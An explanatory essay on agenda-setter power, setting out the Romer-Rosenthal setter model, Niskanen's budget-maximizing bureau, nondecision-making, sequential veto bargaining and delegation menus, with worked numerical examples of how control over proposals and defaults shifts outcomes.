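# Agenda-setter power: how control of the options steers the person who chooses

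## What it means to control the options

Agenda-setter power is the influence a person has over a decision because they draft the proposals, even though someone else has the right to decide. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to study committees, public budgets and referendums, but it applies wherever one party prepares a choice for another. For example, the head of a company's support team might bring a staffing plan each spring to the manager who oversees customer service. She can approve or refuse it, but she never sees the plans he considered and dropped.

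Suppose that the manager would hire six people if she could pick the number, and that she minds one hire too many as much as one too few. The manager is the *principal*, the person or body with the right to decide. The team head is the *setter*, who drafts the proposals or picks the options that the principal sees. Her *veto* is the right to refuse the plan but not to change it. The *default* is what happens if she refuses everything, here zero hires; the literature also calls it the status quo or the reversion point. Her *ideal point* is the outcome she would pick if every feasible outcome were open, here six hires. Her *acceptance set* contains all outcomes that she likes at least as much as the default. It runs from zero to twelve hires, because both zero and twelve miss her ideal by six. The *option set* is what the team head puts in front of her, in this case a single plan. If that plan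 provides for ten hires and she approves it, the outcome is four hires above her ideal, in the direction he wanted, and those four hires measure his *setter power*.

The manager is right to approve ten hires, because ten is better for her than none. The team head's power therefore doesn't depend on her being careless or deceived. Control of the draft doesn't always move the outcome away from what she wants, however. If the team head also wants six hires, he will write six into the plan, and his setter power will be zero even though he still has full control of the draft.

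### Proposing, withholding, selecting and ordering

Offering a single plan is the simplest way to use control of the options, since it leaves the manager with one alternative to the default. The team head can also keep the default in place by proposing nothing, which is called *gatekeeping*. Suppose the manager would rather the team shrank by two this year, but company rules allow only the team head to submit a staffing plan. If he submits none, the team keeps its size, and the manager's veto is useless because there is no plan to reject.

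He can instead bring the manager a list of plans and choose what goes on it. If the list offers eight, ten and twelve hires, she picks eight. By any ordinary standard she has chosen freely among real alternatives, but she still ends up two hires above her ideal of six.

The order of the list matters least to a principal who knows what she wants and reads to the end, since she will pick the plan for eight wherever it appears. It matters more if she stops reading early, because the plans on the last page are then, in practice, not among her options. It can matter a great deal when a group votes on options two at a time and discards the losers. Suppose the first member of a three-person board ranks three plans A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Plan A beats B by two votes to one, and by the same margin B beats C and C beats A. If the board first votes on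 A against B and then puts the winner against C, it ends with C. If it first votes on B against C and then puts the winner against A, it ends with A. The plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can decide which of the three the board adopts.

Controlling the options differs from giving advice or information, which influences a choice by changing the principal's beliefs. When the team head tells the manager that waiting times will double without ten new people, he is trying to change what she believes, and she can discount the claim or ask somebody else. When he leaves the plan for six out of the folder, she cannot approve it, even if all her beliefs are accurate. The distinction is clearest where the rules forbid the principal to add or amend options. If the manager may send him back for another draft, the plan for six is out of reach only as long as she does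 not think to ask for it, or believes him when he calls it unworkable. In much real drafting, control of the options probably depends partly on what the principal does not know.

### The median voter as a benchmark

To measure how far a setter has moved an outcome, we need to know what the outcome would have been without him. For a single principal, that is her ideal point. For a committee or an electorate, the usual benchmark comes from Black (1948), *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*. Vlek's lecture slides on the paper, *Duncan Black*, describe a procedure in which the committee votes on every motion against every other and adopts the one, if any, that wins a simple majority each time.

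Black's result requires the motions to lie along one line, such as a number of hires, and each member's preferences to be *single-peaked*, meaning that a member likes an outcome less the further it is from his or her ideal on either side. Suppose five directors' ideal numbers of hires are 2, 4, 6, 9 and 15. Six beats any lower number with the votes of the directors at 6, 9 and 15, and any higher number with the votes of those at 2, 4 and 6. The winner is therefore the ideal of the middle, or *median*, member. Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, had already studied voting on how much of a collectively supplied good to produce, and later authors cite Bowen and Black together for the finding that majority voting leads to the median voter's ideal.

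Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the median voter theorem does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. For such elections, they show that, under certain conditions, no rival can defeat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs a 64% majority to win.

For the study of setters, the more important limit is Black's explicit assumption: "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions". Somebody has to move the motion for six hires before it can win. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, point out that scholars usually justify the median outcome by imagining two candidates who compete for office, each of whom does best by offering what the median voter wants. When one group has a monopoly on proposals, voters must choose between its proposal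 and the default, and the median voter cannot hold out until someone proposes her ideal. The next section derives their setter model, which shows how far the outcome then moves.

Romer and Rosenthal also point out a drawback of open competition. In one of their examples, three voters decide how much to spend on a new bridge to replace an old one. If the old bridge is good enough, the voters on either side of the median prefer keeping it to building the median voter's favourite. Over some range of the old bridge's quality, no option beats all the others, even though everybody's preferences over spending are single-peaked. Majority preferences then form a cycle, as they did on the board of three, whereas a controlled agenda always produces a decision.

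### Niskanen's bureau

Romer and Rosenthal took their picture of the setter from the economist William Niskanen. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen 1968), the article that grew into his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), contains the core of the argument. He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, since salary, reputation, power and ease of management all rise with it. The bureau offers its *sponsor*, the body that pays, a whole programme for a whole budget instead of selling its output by the unit. This gives it the market power of a monopolist who can present buyers with an "all-or-nothing choice".

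His numerical example shows how much that is worth. Let the value of one more unit of service be 200 − Q, where Q is the number of units already supplied, and let the unit cost be 75 + 0.25Q. A competitive industry would expand until the value of another unit equals its cost:

200 − Q = 75 + 0.25Q, so Q = 100.

At that point the buyers pay 10,000 for services worth 15,000 to them and keep a surplus of 5,000. The bureau head asks a different question, namely how large a programme can become before its total cost exceeds its total value to the sponsor:

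200Q − Q²/2 = 75Q + 0.25Q², so Q ≈ 166.7.

The programme is now two-thirds larger, and its budget and its value to the sponsor are both 19,444, which leaves no surplus. In setter terms, with no programme as the default, the bureau head has chosen the largest programme in the sponsor's acceptance set. The bureau produces the service at the lowest cost and spends its whole budget doing so, but it produces too much of the service. What Niskanen called "fat", a budget larger than the programme needs, appears in the model only when demand is very high relative to cost.

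The assumptions of Niskanen's model are weaker than its arithmetic. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, call its account of decision making peculiar. In the model, the legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of service, and the bureau head then picks the combination he likes. No sensible buyer would reveal this, and in actual budgeting the legislature makes the final choice. Late in his book, Niskanen offered a justification. Legislators who want a great deal of a service tend to sit on the committee that oversees it, and that committee presents a single budget for the full legislature to accept or reject. But in that case, Miller and Moe observe, the committee controls the options. The bureau instead has a monopoly on information about costs. Niskanen's model merges these two kinds of power, although control of the options affects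 what legislators can choose and control of information affects what they believe. Miller and Moe also doubt that such high-demand committees are the norm, because studies of budgeting describe appropriations committees as frugal.

Tests have found little support for the full theory. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared two of its implications, about the demand for public services and for public-sector labour, with existing research and found support for neither. Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, an obituary by a former student, calls the empirical record mixed and notes that any test must also assume something about how closely the sponsor watches the bureau. Niskanen himself moved away from pure budget maximization in 1975, when he let bureaucrats care about income and perquisites. The all-or-nothing offer does not depend on budget maximization,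 because it gives an advantage to anyone who wants more than the principal does, whether out of ambition or, like many school superintendents, out of sincere belief in the service.

### Issues that never reach a decision

Political scientists came to the same subject through disputes about who really governs. In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider contrasted politics with a college debate, in which both sides agree on the question beforehand. Opponents in politics rarely do, he argued, because "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power" (as quoted on Quotewise, a quotation site). The claim turned attention from how people choose to the options they are given, but it is sweeping and comes without a model of when defining the alternatives matters a lot and when it matters little.

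Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz built on his work. Their essay *Two Faces of Power* (1962) challenged researchers who measured power by watching who prevailed in open decisions. They argued that a person can also exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep an issue out of public debate. When this works best, no decision on the issue is made, so there is none to observe. They named this practice *nondecision-making* in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) and illustrated it with a study of a small American town, which the study called Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that few of the town's leaders were professionals, and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote.

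This goes beyond gatekeeping. The team head who submits no plan is an identifiable person making an identifiable choice, whereas in Springdale the people with a proposal held it back themselves, and the leaders may not have known they were preventing anything. Critics have complained that such a broad concept is hard to study. According to *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), the approach does not help empirical analysis and only encourages attention to political minutiae. Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of the objection. They conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that a researcher can still observe the unvoiced grievance and the practices that keep it unvoiced. That answer works for Springdale, where sociologists studied the town at first hand, but less well for anyone who has only a record of votes.

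They also used the word "power" more narrowly than setter theorists do. For them, power requires a conflict of interests and a threat of sanctions. A President who sends Congress only bills that most members will find palatable does not have power over Congress just because all the bills pass. The team head who asks for ten hires has likewise trimmed his request to what the manager will accept. Yet the outcome is four hires away from the manager's ideal, and the threat, if it is one, is the default that takes effect if she refuses.

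### Kinds of evidence

Setter power is a distance from an ideal point, and it is hard to study mainly because people rarely write their ideal points down. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, lists what an analyst must specify before agenda control yields any prediction: the preferences of setters and voters, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and what each participant knows.

In a laboratory, the experimenter can fix all of these except the voters' foresight. The experimenter sets the schedule that determines subjects' earnings, so knows their ideal points, and can change the default between rounds. Such experiments can establish whether setters exploit their advantage and whether responders let them, but not how many real offices resemble the laboratory.

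Votes and budgets have real stakes, but researchers must infer what the voters wanted. The best cases are those where the default varies for reasons that today's setter did not choose. Romer and Rosenthal found one in Oregon, where a school board could levy a certain amount without asking the voters. State law based that amount on the district's finances in 1916 and raised it by 6% a year. Other things being equal, districts with a low 1916 base should spend more sixty years later if the board controls the agenda, but the base should make no difference if proposals are competitive.

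Case reports on officials and managers can include the plans that somebody dropped, and sometimes the reason, which voting data lack. But these reports are a biased sample because people write up the striking episodes, and nobody can observe what the leader would have chosen from a longer list. Experiments that give some people a filtered list and others the complete one come closest to measuring setter power directly, because the second group's choices show what the first group would have picked from the complete list. Tests of language models can show whether a system tilts the options it drafts, but not whether a person would go along.

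Records of what people approve are the most plentiful evidence of who holds power, and the easiest to misread. In his study of New Haven, the political scientist Robert Dahl concluded that a citizens' commission had almost no power because it had neither initiated proposals nor vetoed any of the mayor's. *Two Faces of Power* presents it as equally plausible that the commission was so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would have opposed. A principal who approves everything may be getting exactly what she wants, or only slightly more than she would get by refusing.

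## The setter model: one proposal, accept or refuse

The setter model predicts the outcome when one person, the setter, makes a single proposal and another, the principal, can only accept or refuse it. Romer and Rosenthal built the model for referendums, but it is easiest to follow with one setter and one principal. Cameron and McCarty's (2004) review, *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, solves this version for every arrangement of the two players' preferences.

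Every possible outcome is a point on a line, such as a budget in thousands. The principal's ideal point is p, and she cares only about how far the outcome x is from it, so her utility is −|x − p|. The setter's ideal point is s, and his utility is −|x − s|. The setter moves first and proposes one point or nothing. If he proposes a point, the principal accepts or refuses it. The outcome is the proposal if she accepts it, and the default d otherwise.

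To solve the model, start with the principal's reply. She accepts x if it is at least as close to her ideal as the default is, that is, if |x − p| ≤ |d − p|. When d lies below p, it misses her ideal by p − d, so the highest outcome she accepts is the one that misses by the same amount on the other side:

p + (p − d) = 2p − d.

Her acceptance set therefore runs from d to 2p − d. In the model, she accepts when she is indifferent. This assumption matters little, since the setter could always get her to accept by asking for slightly less.

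The setter can predict her reply, so he looks for the point in her acceptance set that he likes best:

- If s lies inside the set, he proposes s and gets exactly what he wants.
- If s lies above the set, he proposes its upper end, 2p − d.
- If s lies below d, she will accept nothing that he prefers to the default, so he proposes nothing and d stays in place.

When the default lies above her ideal, the same reasoning applies with the directions reversed.

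Now let the principal's ideal be 50 and the setter's 100. The outcome depends on the default as follows:

| Default | Acceptance set | Outcome | Setter power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 | 0 |

With a default of 20, the setter proposes 80 and the principal accepts, although she gains nothing by it. The default is 30 below her ideal and the proposal is 30 above it. The outcome is now 20 units from the setter's ideal instead of 80, so he gains 60. An outcome of 50 would have given each of them a gain of 30, but the setter gets the whole 60 because he controls the proposal.

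The veto limits the setter's power. In lecture slides, Lupia (2004) presents the model as delegation between an agent who proposes and a principal who can veto, and contrasts it with the hypothesis that agenda control implies unlimited power. With a default of 40, the setter wants 100 but has to settle for 60. But the veto guarantees the principal only that she will do no worse than the default, so the worse the default is for her, the less the veto protects her.

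### How a worse default helps the setter

The upper end of the acceptance set is 2p − d, so as long as the setter's ideal is out of reach, lowering the default by one unit raises the outcome by one unit. The outcome is exactly as far from the principal's ideal as the default is. Anyone who makes the default ten units worse therefore moves the outcome ten units farther from her ideal, even though she accepts the proposal and never has to live with the default.

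A worse default does not help every setter. A setter whose ideal is 60 gets 60 whether the default is 40 or zero, because the principal would accept 60 in either case. A low default leaves the principal worse off only when the setter wants much more than she does.

If the default lies above her ideal, a setter who wants more than the default cannot gain by making a proposal. Suppose the default is 70 and he wants 100. She will reject anything above 70 and he doesn't want anything below it, so he proposes nothing and 70 stands. With this setter, the outcome is lowest when the default equals her ideal, and it rises as the default moves away in either direction.

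When the chooser's ideal rises, the setter's proposal rises by twice as much. If the default is 20, for example, a rise in her ideal from 50 to 55 raises the proposal from 80 to 90. She therefore gains by seeming to want less than she does. If her ideal is 50 but the setter thinks it is 40, he will propose 60, which is only 10 above her ideal.

The simple model places outcomes on a line for convenience. Cameron and McCarty note that most of its predictions would also hold for outcomes that differ in several respects, provided that the setter and the principal each act as one person.

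### Voters who approve a budget

In the 1978 paper, Romer and Rosenthal replace the single principal with an electorate. A setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of public spending, which takes effect if a majority approves it. Otherwise spending is set at a default fixed by law, for instance zero or last year's budget. The setter wants the largest budget that can pass. Each voter weighs the service against the private consumption lost to taxes, and under standard assumptions about tastes and taxes, each voter's preferences over spending are single-peaked. Everyone votes, and the setter knows every voter's preferences.

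Their first proposition concerns two defaults, one of which every voter likes at least as much as the other and at least one voter likes more. The setter cannot get a larger budget approved against the better default than against the worse one. Anyone who would vote for a budget over the better default would also vote for it over the worse one, so every budget that passes against the better default also passes against the worse one. The argument depends only on how voters rank the defaults, not on how much money either involves.

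Voters will often disagree about that ranking, since some want more spending than others. The second proposition does not require them to agree. If the default is below the median voter's ideal and relies on the same taxes as the proposals, lowering it leads to an approved budget at least as large. For example, a voter who prefers a proposal of 70 to a default of 40 must have an ideal above 40, so she also prefers 40 to 20, and therefore 70 to 20. Lowering the default from 40 to 20 thus loses the proposal no votes. If the default is at or above the median voter's ideal, no larger budget can win a majority, and the setter leaves the default in place. Oregon's school districts, with their inherited tax bases, offered a way to test this second proposition.

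Giving voters a say over more of the budget can lead to higher spending. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a large majority of voters may be better off when the setter can levy some tax without a vote than when he needs approval for all of it. Suppose every voter has symmetric preferences and the median voter's ideal is 50. If the school board gets no money without a vote, it can win approval for 100. If the law lets it spend 40 without a vote, the most it can win is 60. That outcome is 40 units closer to the median voter's ideal, even though she has less power to refuse spending.

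In their example of three voters and an old bridge, a highway department makes the proposal, and the new bridge can only be built if the old one comes down. The old bridge is therefore the default if voters refuse. Suppose the voters' ideal spending is 30, 50 and 70 million, and let r be the furthest that each would go from their ideal before preferring to keep the old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the larger r is.

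If the old bridge is close to collapse and r is 40, the voter at 50 accepts anything up to 90 million. The voter at 70 would also accept 90, so the department gets it, even though all three voters would prefer to spend 70. If the bridge is in better repair and r is 25, the department gets 75. If r is 16, it gets 66, but a smaller proposal of 50, the median voter's favourite, would fail because the voters at 30 and 70 would both rather keep the old bridge. Once r falls below 10, no budget can win two votes, so the old bridge stays. By contrast, Romer and Rosenthal observe that in a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge, if one is worth building at all, does not depend on the quality of the old one.

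Romer and Rosenthal's own diagram uses less regular preferences, and there the voter whose approval limits the department changes four times as the old bridge improves. The median voter is decisive at first, then each of the other two in turn, then the median voter again, and finally one of the others. Niskanen and others had treated voters with middling demand as the decisive ones, but Romer and Rosenthal call that misleading in this setting. A setter who knew only what the median voter wanted could easily ask for the wrong amount.

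It makes little difference if the setter does not want an unlimited budget. Suppose the voter at 70 drafts the proposals herself. Against the worst bridge, she asks for 70, whereas the department would ask for 90. Against the bridge with r at 16, she asks for 66, as the department does, because she cannot get closer to 70.

Romer and Rosenthal used this result to warn about *zero-base budgeting*, a reform proposed at the time. Legislation before the US Congress in 1976 would have required a review of federal programmes from zero at least every five years, to weed out unnecessary ones. Most critics objected to the amount of work, or to sending programmes such as national defence back to zero during the review. Romer and Rosenthal added that the reform might strengthen the agencies whose programmes a majority wanted to keep. If Congress would choose 50, an agency that wants 100 gets 60 when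 the default is last year's budget of 40, but gets 100 when the default is zero.

They acknowledged that this went beyond their formal model. It also holds only if the agencies keep control of the proposals, since a committee with time to rewrite a budget can protect itself. But they thought the reviews might swamp the committees and make them lax about programmes that nobody wanted to abolish. They concluded that a default above zero would control budgets more effectively in important areas of spending.

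### The veto that nobody uses

Nobody refuses a proposal in any of these examples, because the setter knows what the principal will accept and gains nothing by offering what she would turn down. Cameron and McCarty give this as the model's first prediction, and they stress that we can therefore learn nothing about how much power a veto confers from how often it is used.

Suppose three managers, each with an ideal of 50, have approved every plan put to them for ten years. The first has a team head who also wants 50, and she gets 50. The second has a team head who wants 100 and a default of 40, and she gets 60. The third also has a team head who wants 100, but her default is zero, and she gets 100. All three have the same approval record, but only the second manager's veto changes her outcome. Without it, her team head would take 100. The third manager's team head gets 100 despite her veto,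 so he has as much power as if he made the decision himself.

Shareholder votes raise the same difficulty. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), a study of online organizations whose digital token holders vote, summarizes earlier research on companies, where proposals sponsored by management pass at very high rates. Managers may be exploiting their control of the agenda, or they may be proposing what shareholders want. The same research finds that management wins close votes disproportionately often. This could happen because management, as the setter, asks for as much as a bare majority will accept, or because it canvasses for the last few votes it needs.

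An observer could tell the three managers apart only by knowing their ideal points or seeing what happens when the default changes. If the default rose from zero to 40 for the manager who gets 100, her outcome would fall to 60. The manager whose team head shares her ideal would get 50 whatever the default.

### What happens when an assumption fails

Rosenthal himself later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. For example, it assumes that the setter knows what the principal wants. If he has to guess what she will accept, he may ask for too much, and she may refuse. He may also prefer to offer several options, as the proposer does in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020).

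The model also allows only one vote. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, regard known preferences and a single offer as important benchmark assumptions that many applications should relax. Romer and Rosenthal had begun to relax both in a follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), which covers uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. Further offers change nothing when the setter faces a single principal whose preferences are known, but when a group votes, they can remove all the protection a good default gives. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, find that a setter who can keep tailoring new proposals gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, if the range of possible policies is rich enough.

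The ban on amendments matters at least as much. Garrett and McCubbins's *When Voters Make Laws* describes voters who cannot change a local bond measure and so face a Hobson's choice, for example between overcrowded schools and the particular bond on the ballot. If the principal could amend, she would change any proposal to her ideal of 50, and the setter's only remaining power would be to make no proposal.

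Because of that remaining power, the right to amend can leave her worse off. Suppose the default is 40 and the setter's ideal is 44. If she can only accept or refuse, he proposes 44 and she accepts, since 44 is closer than 40 to her ideal of 50. If she can amend, he expects to end up with 50, which he likes less than the default, so he proposes nothing and she gets 40. She would do better if she could commit in advance not to amend his proposal.

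In the 1978 model the setter also cannot choose the default. If he could, a setter who wants 100 would set it at zero. He might not need formal authority to do so. A team head can worsen his manager's default by letting staff contracts lapse before he presents his plan, or by being able to make her life unpleasant if she refuses it. If the principal instead controls the default and sets it at her own ideal, the setter's power disappears. People also compare a proposal with the default they expect, whatever the law prescribes. For example, if voters believe that the state will rescue a school district whose budget they reject, they will compare the budget with the rescue.

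Her refusal has to be final, too. Cameron and McCarty add a legislator whose vote decides whether Congress overrides a presidential veto. Congress needs a bill that either the president or this legislator likes at least as much as the default. Suppose Congress wants 100, the president 50 and the legislator 60, and the default is 40. The legislator accepts anything up to 2 × 60 − 40 = 80, so Congress passes 80. The president ends up 30 units from his ideal, although the default was only 10 away. A manager whose superior can overrule her refusals is in a similar position.

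Finally, the principal must be able to tell what a proposal would do for her. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a principal who may lack the expertise to do so. In its example, the setter privately sees a number of workable policies and proposes one. Each policy gives him x and her 2 − x, while the default gives both of them zero. Across policies, x is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, so a policy picked at random would give her 1 on average.

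If the setter knows that the chooser cannot evaluate his proposal, he will pick the policy with the highest x. With three policies to choose from, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83. She gains slightly on average, so she approves. With a fourth policy, the average rises to about 2.08, and approving would on average leave her worse off than the default. She therefore refuses any proposal, and he gains nothing from controlling the options.

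Refusals remain common even if she can sometimes judge a proposal. Suppose there are eight policies and a one-in-four chance that she can evaluate the one the setter proposes. Because she might recognize and refuse a bad proposal, he proposes something that benefits them both about 84% of the time. Yet when she cannot evaluate the proposal, she approves it only about 17% of the time, because if she approved more readily, he would more often propose a policy that benefits only him. About two-thirds of all proposals fail. If a random draw chose the proposal instead, his average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and hers from 0.10 to 1.03.

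These results assume that the principal asks why the setter chose this proposal and knows roughly how many others he could have chosen. If she took his proposals at face value, she would approve them, and he would always get his favourite policy. The power the setter gains from her lack of expertise therefore depends on how suspicious she is.

### The case for a controlled agenda

Romer and Rosenthal granted that a monopoly on proposals may have troubling effects on efficiency, but they did not conclude that it is always worse than open competition. A controlled agenda guarantees a decision, which open majority voting cannot do, and it seems to minimize the resources needed to reach one. They noted that dictatorship shares this second advantage.

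The guarantee of a decision matters only to groups. A single principal with consistent preferences can rank all the options herself without running into cycles. She would let someone else write the draft to save time and effort, but the setter can then move the outcome away from her ideal. If her ideal is 50 and the setter's is 100, the outcome is 10 units from her ideal with a default of 40 and 50 units from it with a default of zero.

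## Repeated proposals, unknown preferences and rival setters

Relaxing the basic model's assumptions gives the setter more power in some cases and less in others. In the baseline case, the default is 20, the principal's ideal is 50, the setter's ideal is 100, and the setter gets 80.

### Making one proposal after another

Suppose the setter can make several proposals in a row, and each one that passes becomes the new default. He gains nothing from the extra proposals if he faces a single principal whose preferences he knows. Once 80 is the default, she will accept only outcomes from 20 to 80, and he likes none of them better than 80. He can't lead her past 80 in small steps either. She won't approve a series of changes that she expects to end in something worse than 20, because she can keep 20 by refusing everything. Even if she doesn't look ahead, she approves only steps that are at least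 as good for her as the current default, so no series of them can leave her worse off than when she began.

A committee lacks this protection, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ali and colleagues show how far a setter can exploit such cycles in a model of a legislature. The setter makes one proposal in each of a fixed number of rounds. A majority vote decides whether it replaces the current default, and the default after the last round takes effect. He doesn't announce his proposals in advance, so he can adapt each one to the result of the previous vote. The voters look ahead, and nobody can make binding promises.

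The result depends on a condition called *manipulability*. A choice is manipulable if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another outcome that he and a majority of voters both strictly prefer. Given enough rounds, the setter gets his favourite in every equilibrium, whatever the original default, if and only if the choice is manipulable.

An example from the paper needs only three voters and four plans:

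| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The current plan is Z, which the setter likes least. Y beats Z with votes from voters 2 and 3, X beats Y with votes from voters 1 and 2, and W beats X with votes from voters 1 and 3. The setter also prefers each change, so the choice is manipulable. With three rounds, he proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass.

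We can see why voters who look ahead let this happen by working backward from the last round. In that round, the setter proposes his favorite among the plans that beat the current default. He proposes Y if the default is Z, X if the default is Y, and W if the default is X.

In the second round, Y is the default and he proposes X. If X passes, the last round will end in W. If X fails, the last round will end in X anyway. The voters are really choosing between W and X, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W.

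In the first round, Z is the default and he proposes Y. If Y passes, the process ends in W, as we have just seen. If Y fails, he has two rounds left, enough to get from Z to X. The voters are again effectively choosing between W and X, so voters 1 and 3 approve Y.

All three voters prefer Z, the plan they started with, to W. They would gain from a pact to reject every proposal, but voters 2 and 3 would break it in the last round to get Y.

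The setter needs all three rounds, because he would get only Y with one round and only X with two. He also needs to be free to adapt his agenda between rounds. McKelvey (1976) showed that a setter can exploit majority cycles when voters consider only the vote in front of them. Shepsle and Weingast (1984) found that voters who look ahead restrain a setter who must fix his whole agenda beforehand. In this example, the setter would get X at best with a fixed agenda.

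If voter 3 ranked X above W, a majority would refuse to move from X to W, and the setter could never get beyond X. Manipulability also usually fails when the outcomes lie on a line. If the median voter's ideal is 50 and the default is 20, extra rounds leave the outcome at 80. But in the standard model, where voters care about their distance from an ideal point, manipulability almost always holds once policies differ in three or more dimensions. It also holds whenever the setter can add side payments or local projects to a proposal, in which case three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. A setter who faces a committee over a single issue can therefore gain by bundling it with others, including settled issues where he already has what he wants.

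The setter also needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with models in which reconsideration can go on forever and the setter has much less power. They conclude that he does best with a moderate number of rounds, and that if there is no natural deadline, he benefits from inventing an excuse for one.

Finally, no voter may hold a veto. If voter 1 could block any change, she would keep Z, her favourite. A single principal is in effect a committee whose only member has a veto. A board can also refuse any plan, but this collective power does not protect its individual members in the same way.

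### Guessing what will pass

Uncertainty about the principal usually weakens the setter, but further proposals can make up for some of the loss. Romer and Rosenthal studied both effects in their 1979 follow-up. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal 1982) summarizes the theory. The setter knows what citizens want but not who will turn up, because each citizen votes with a fixed probability. If a budget fails, he may call another election, up to a legal limit, and the default stays the same throughout. Citizens judge each proposal against the default without considering that a smaller proposal might follow. Under these conditions, a setter who wants the largest budget on average plans to propose a smaller budget at each successive election.

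Suppose the default is 20 and the decisive voter's ideal is either 50 or 60, with equal probability, depending on who turns up. A proposal of 80 passes in both cases, and a proposal of 100 passes only if the decisive voter's ideal is 60. With only one election, the setter asks for 80, since asking for 100 would bring him an average of only 60. If he can hold a second election with a fresh turnout, he asks for 100 first and for 80 if that fails, and gets an average of 90. The second election helps him only because the voters do not expect it. A voter whose ideal is 60 prefers 80 to 100, so if she expected a second election, she would vote against 100 in the first.

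A single principal is more likely to think this through. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali and colleagues study a setter who doesn't know the principal's ideal point and cannot promise to stop making proposals after a refusal. If both players are patient, the principal's private knowledge can largely cancel the setter's power, because she can hold out for a better proposal, much as shoppers put off buying when they expect a sale.

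Under some conditions, however, there are also equilibria in which the setter does as well as if he could commit in advance, by "leapfrogging". Suppose the default is 20 and the principal's ideal is either 35 or 80. The setter first proposes 50. A principal at 35 accepts, because 50 is as close to her ideal as 20 is. A principal at 80 refuses, because she prefers 100 to 50 and knows that he will propose 100 next. In both cases he gets as much as if he had known her ideal from the start. A shop cannot use its prices this way, because all its customers prefer the lower price.

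### Offering a menu

A setter who is unsure what the principal will veto can also offer her several options at once. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Navin Kartik, Andreas Kleiner and Richard Van Weelden work out which options he should include.

Suppose again that the default is 20 and the setter's ideal is 100. He thinks that the principal's ideal is 40 with a probability of one third and 70 with a probability of two thirds, and he wants the highest outcome on average. His main possibilities are:

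| Offer | Outcome if her ideal is 40 | Outcome if her ideal is 70 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 only | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 only | 20 (she refuses) | 100 | 73.3 |
| 60 or 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 or 100 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| The best offer if he knew her ideal | 60 | 100 | 86.7 |

Offering the principal a choice of 40 or 100 is best for him as long as he doesn't know her ideal. He would like to replace the 40 with 60, which a principal whose ideal is 40 would also accept. But a principal whose ideal is 70 would then choose 60 too, because it is closer to her ideal than 100. For her to choose 100, the lower option can be no higher than 40. At 40, both options are 30 away from her ideal, and the model assumes that she breaks the tie in his favour. As a result, a principal whose ideal is 40 gets exactly what she wants.

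Kartik and his co-authors let the principal's ideal point lie anywhere in a range. They find conditions under which the setter should offer every option between the default and his own ideal. They call this full delegation. Any principal whose ideal is among those options then gets it, and the setter gains little from controlling the options.

Full delegation is best for him, for example, if lower ideals in that range are more likely than higher ones. If he removes the options between 50 and 60, a principal whose ideal is 53 chooses 50, and one whose ideal is 57 chooses 60. When lower ideals are more likely, he loses more often than he gains. A setter who dislikes risk enough will offer the full range even if higher ideals are more likely. At the other extreme, a setter who cares only about the average outcome should offer just his own ideal if higher ideals are more likely. For many common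 distributions, the best menu lies between these extremes and runs from some minimum up to his ideal.

The setter gives the principal less choice when her preferences are likely to be closer to his, because he worries less about a veto. Theories of delegation to experts usually reach the opposite conclusion, that people give more discretion to those who share their aims. Kartik and his co-authors mention the US Congress's funding of the Iraq war in 2007. President Bush vetoed a bill that set a deadline for withdrawing troops, and Congress lacked the votes to override him. Congress then passed a version with vague metrics instead of the deadline, which left him more discretion. The episode fits the theory, but it is hard to use as a test because legislatures also give executives discretion for their expertise.

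These menus rest on the assumption that the setter will not make a better offer after a refusal. This assumption matters least under full delegation, where he has already offered every option that both he and the chooser might want.

A setter therefore gains by knowing the principal better. In the example, learning her ideal would raise his average outcome from 80 to 86.7. The whole gain would come from a principal whose ideal is 40, who would get 60 instead. Kartik and his co-authors show the same effect with normally distributed ideals. Suppose the default is 0, the setter's ideal is 100 and the principal's is 45 on average. As his uncertainty disappears, the lowest option on the menu rises towards 90, which is what he would propose if he knew she wanted 45. If he learns what she wants from her past decisions, his power grows even though the rules have not changed.

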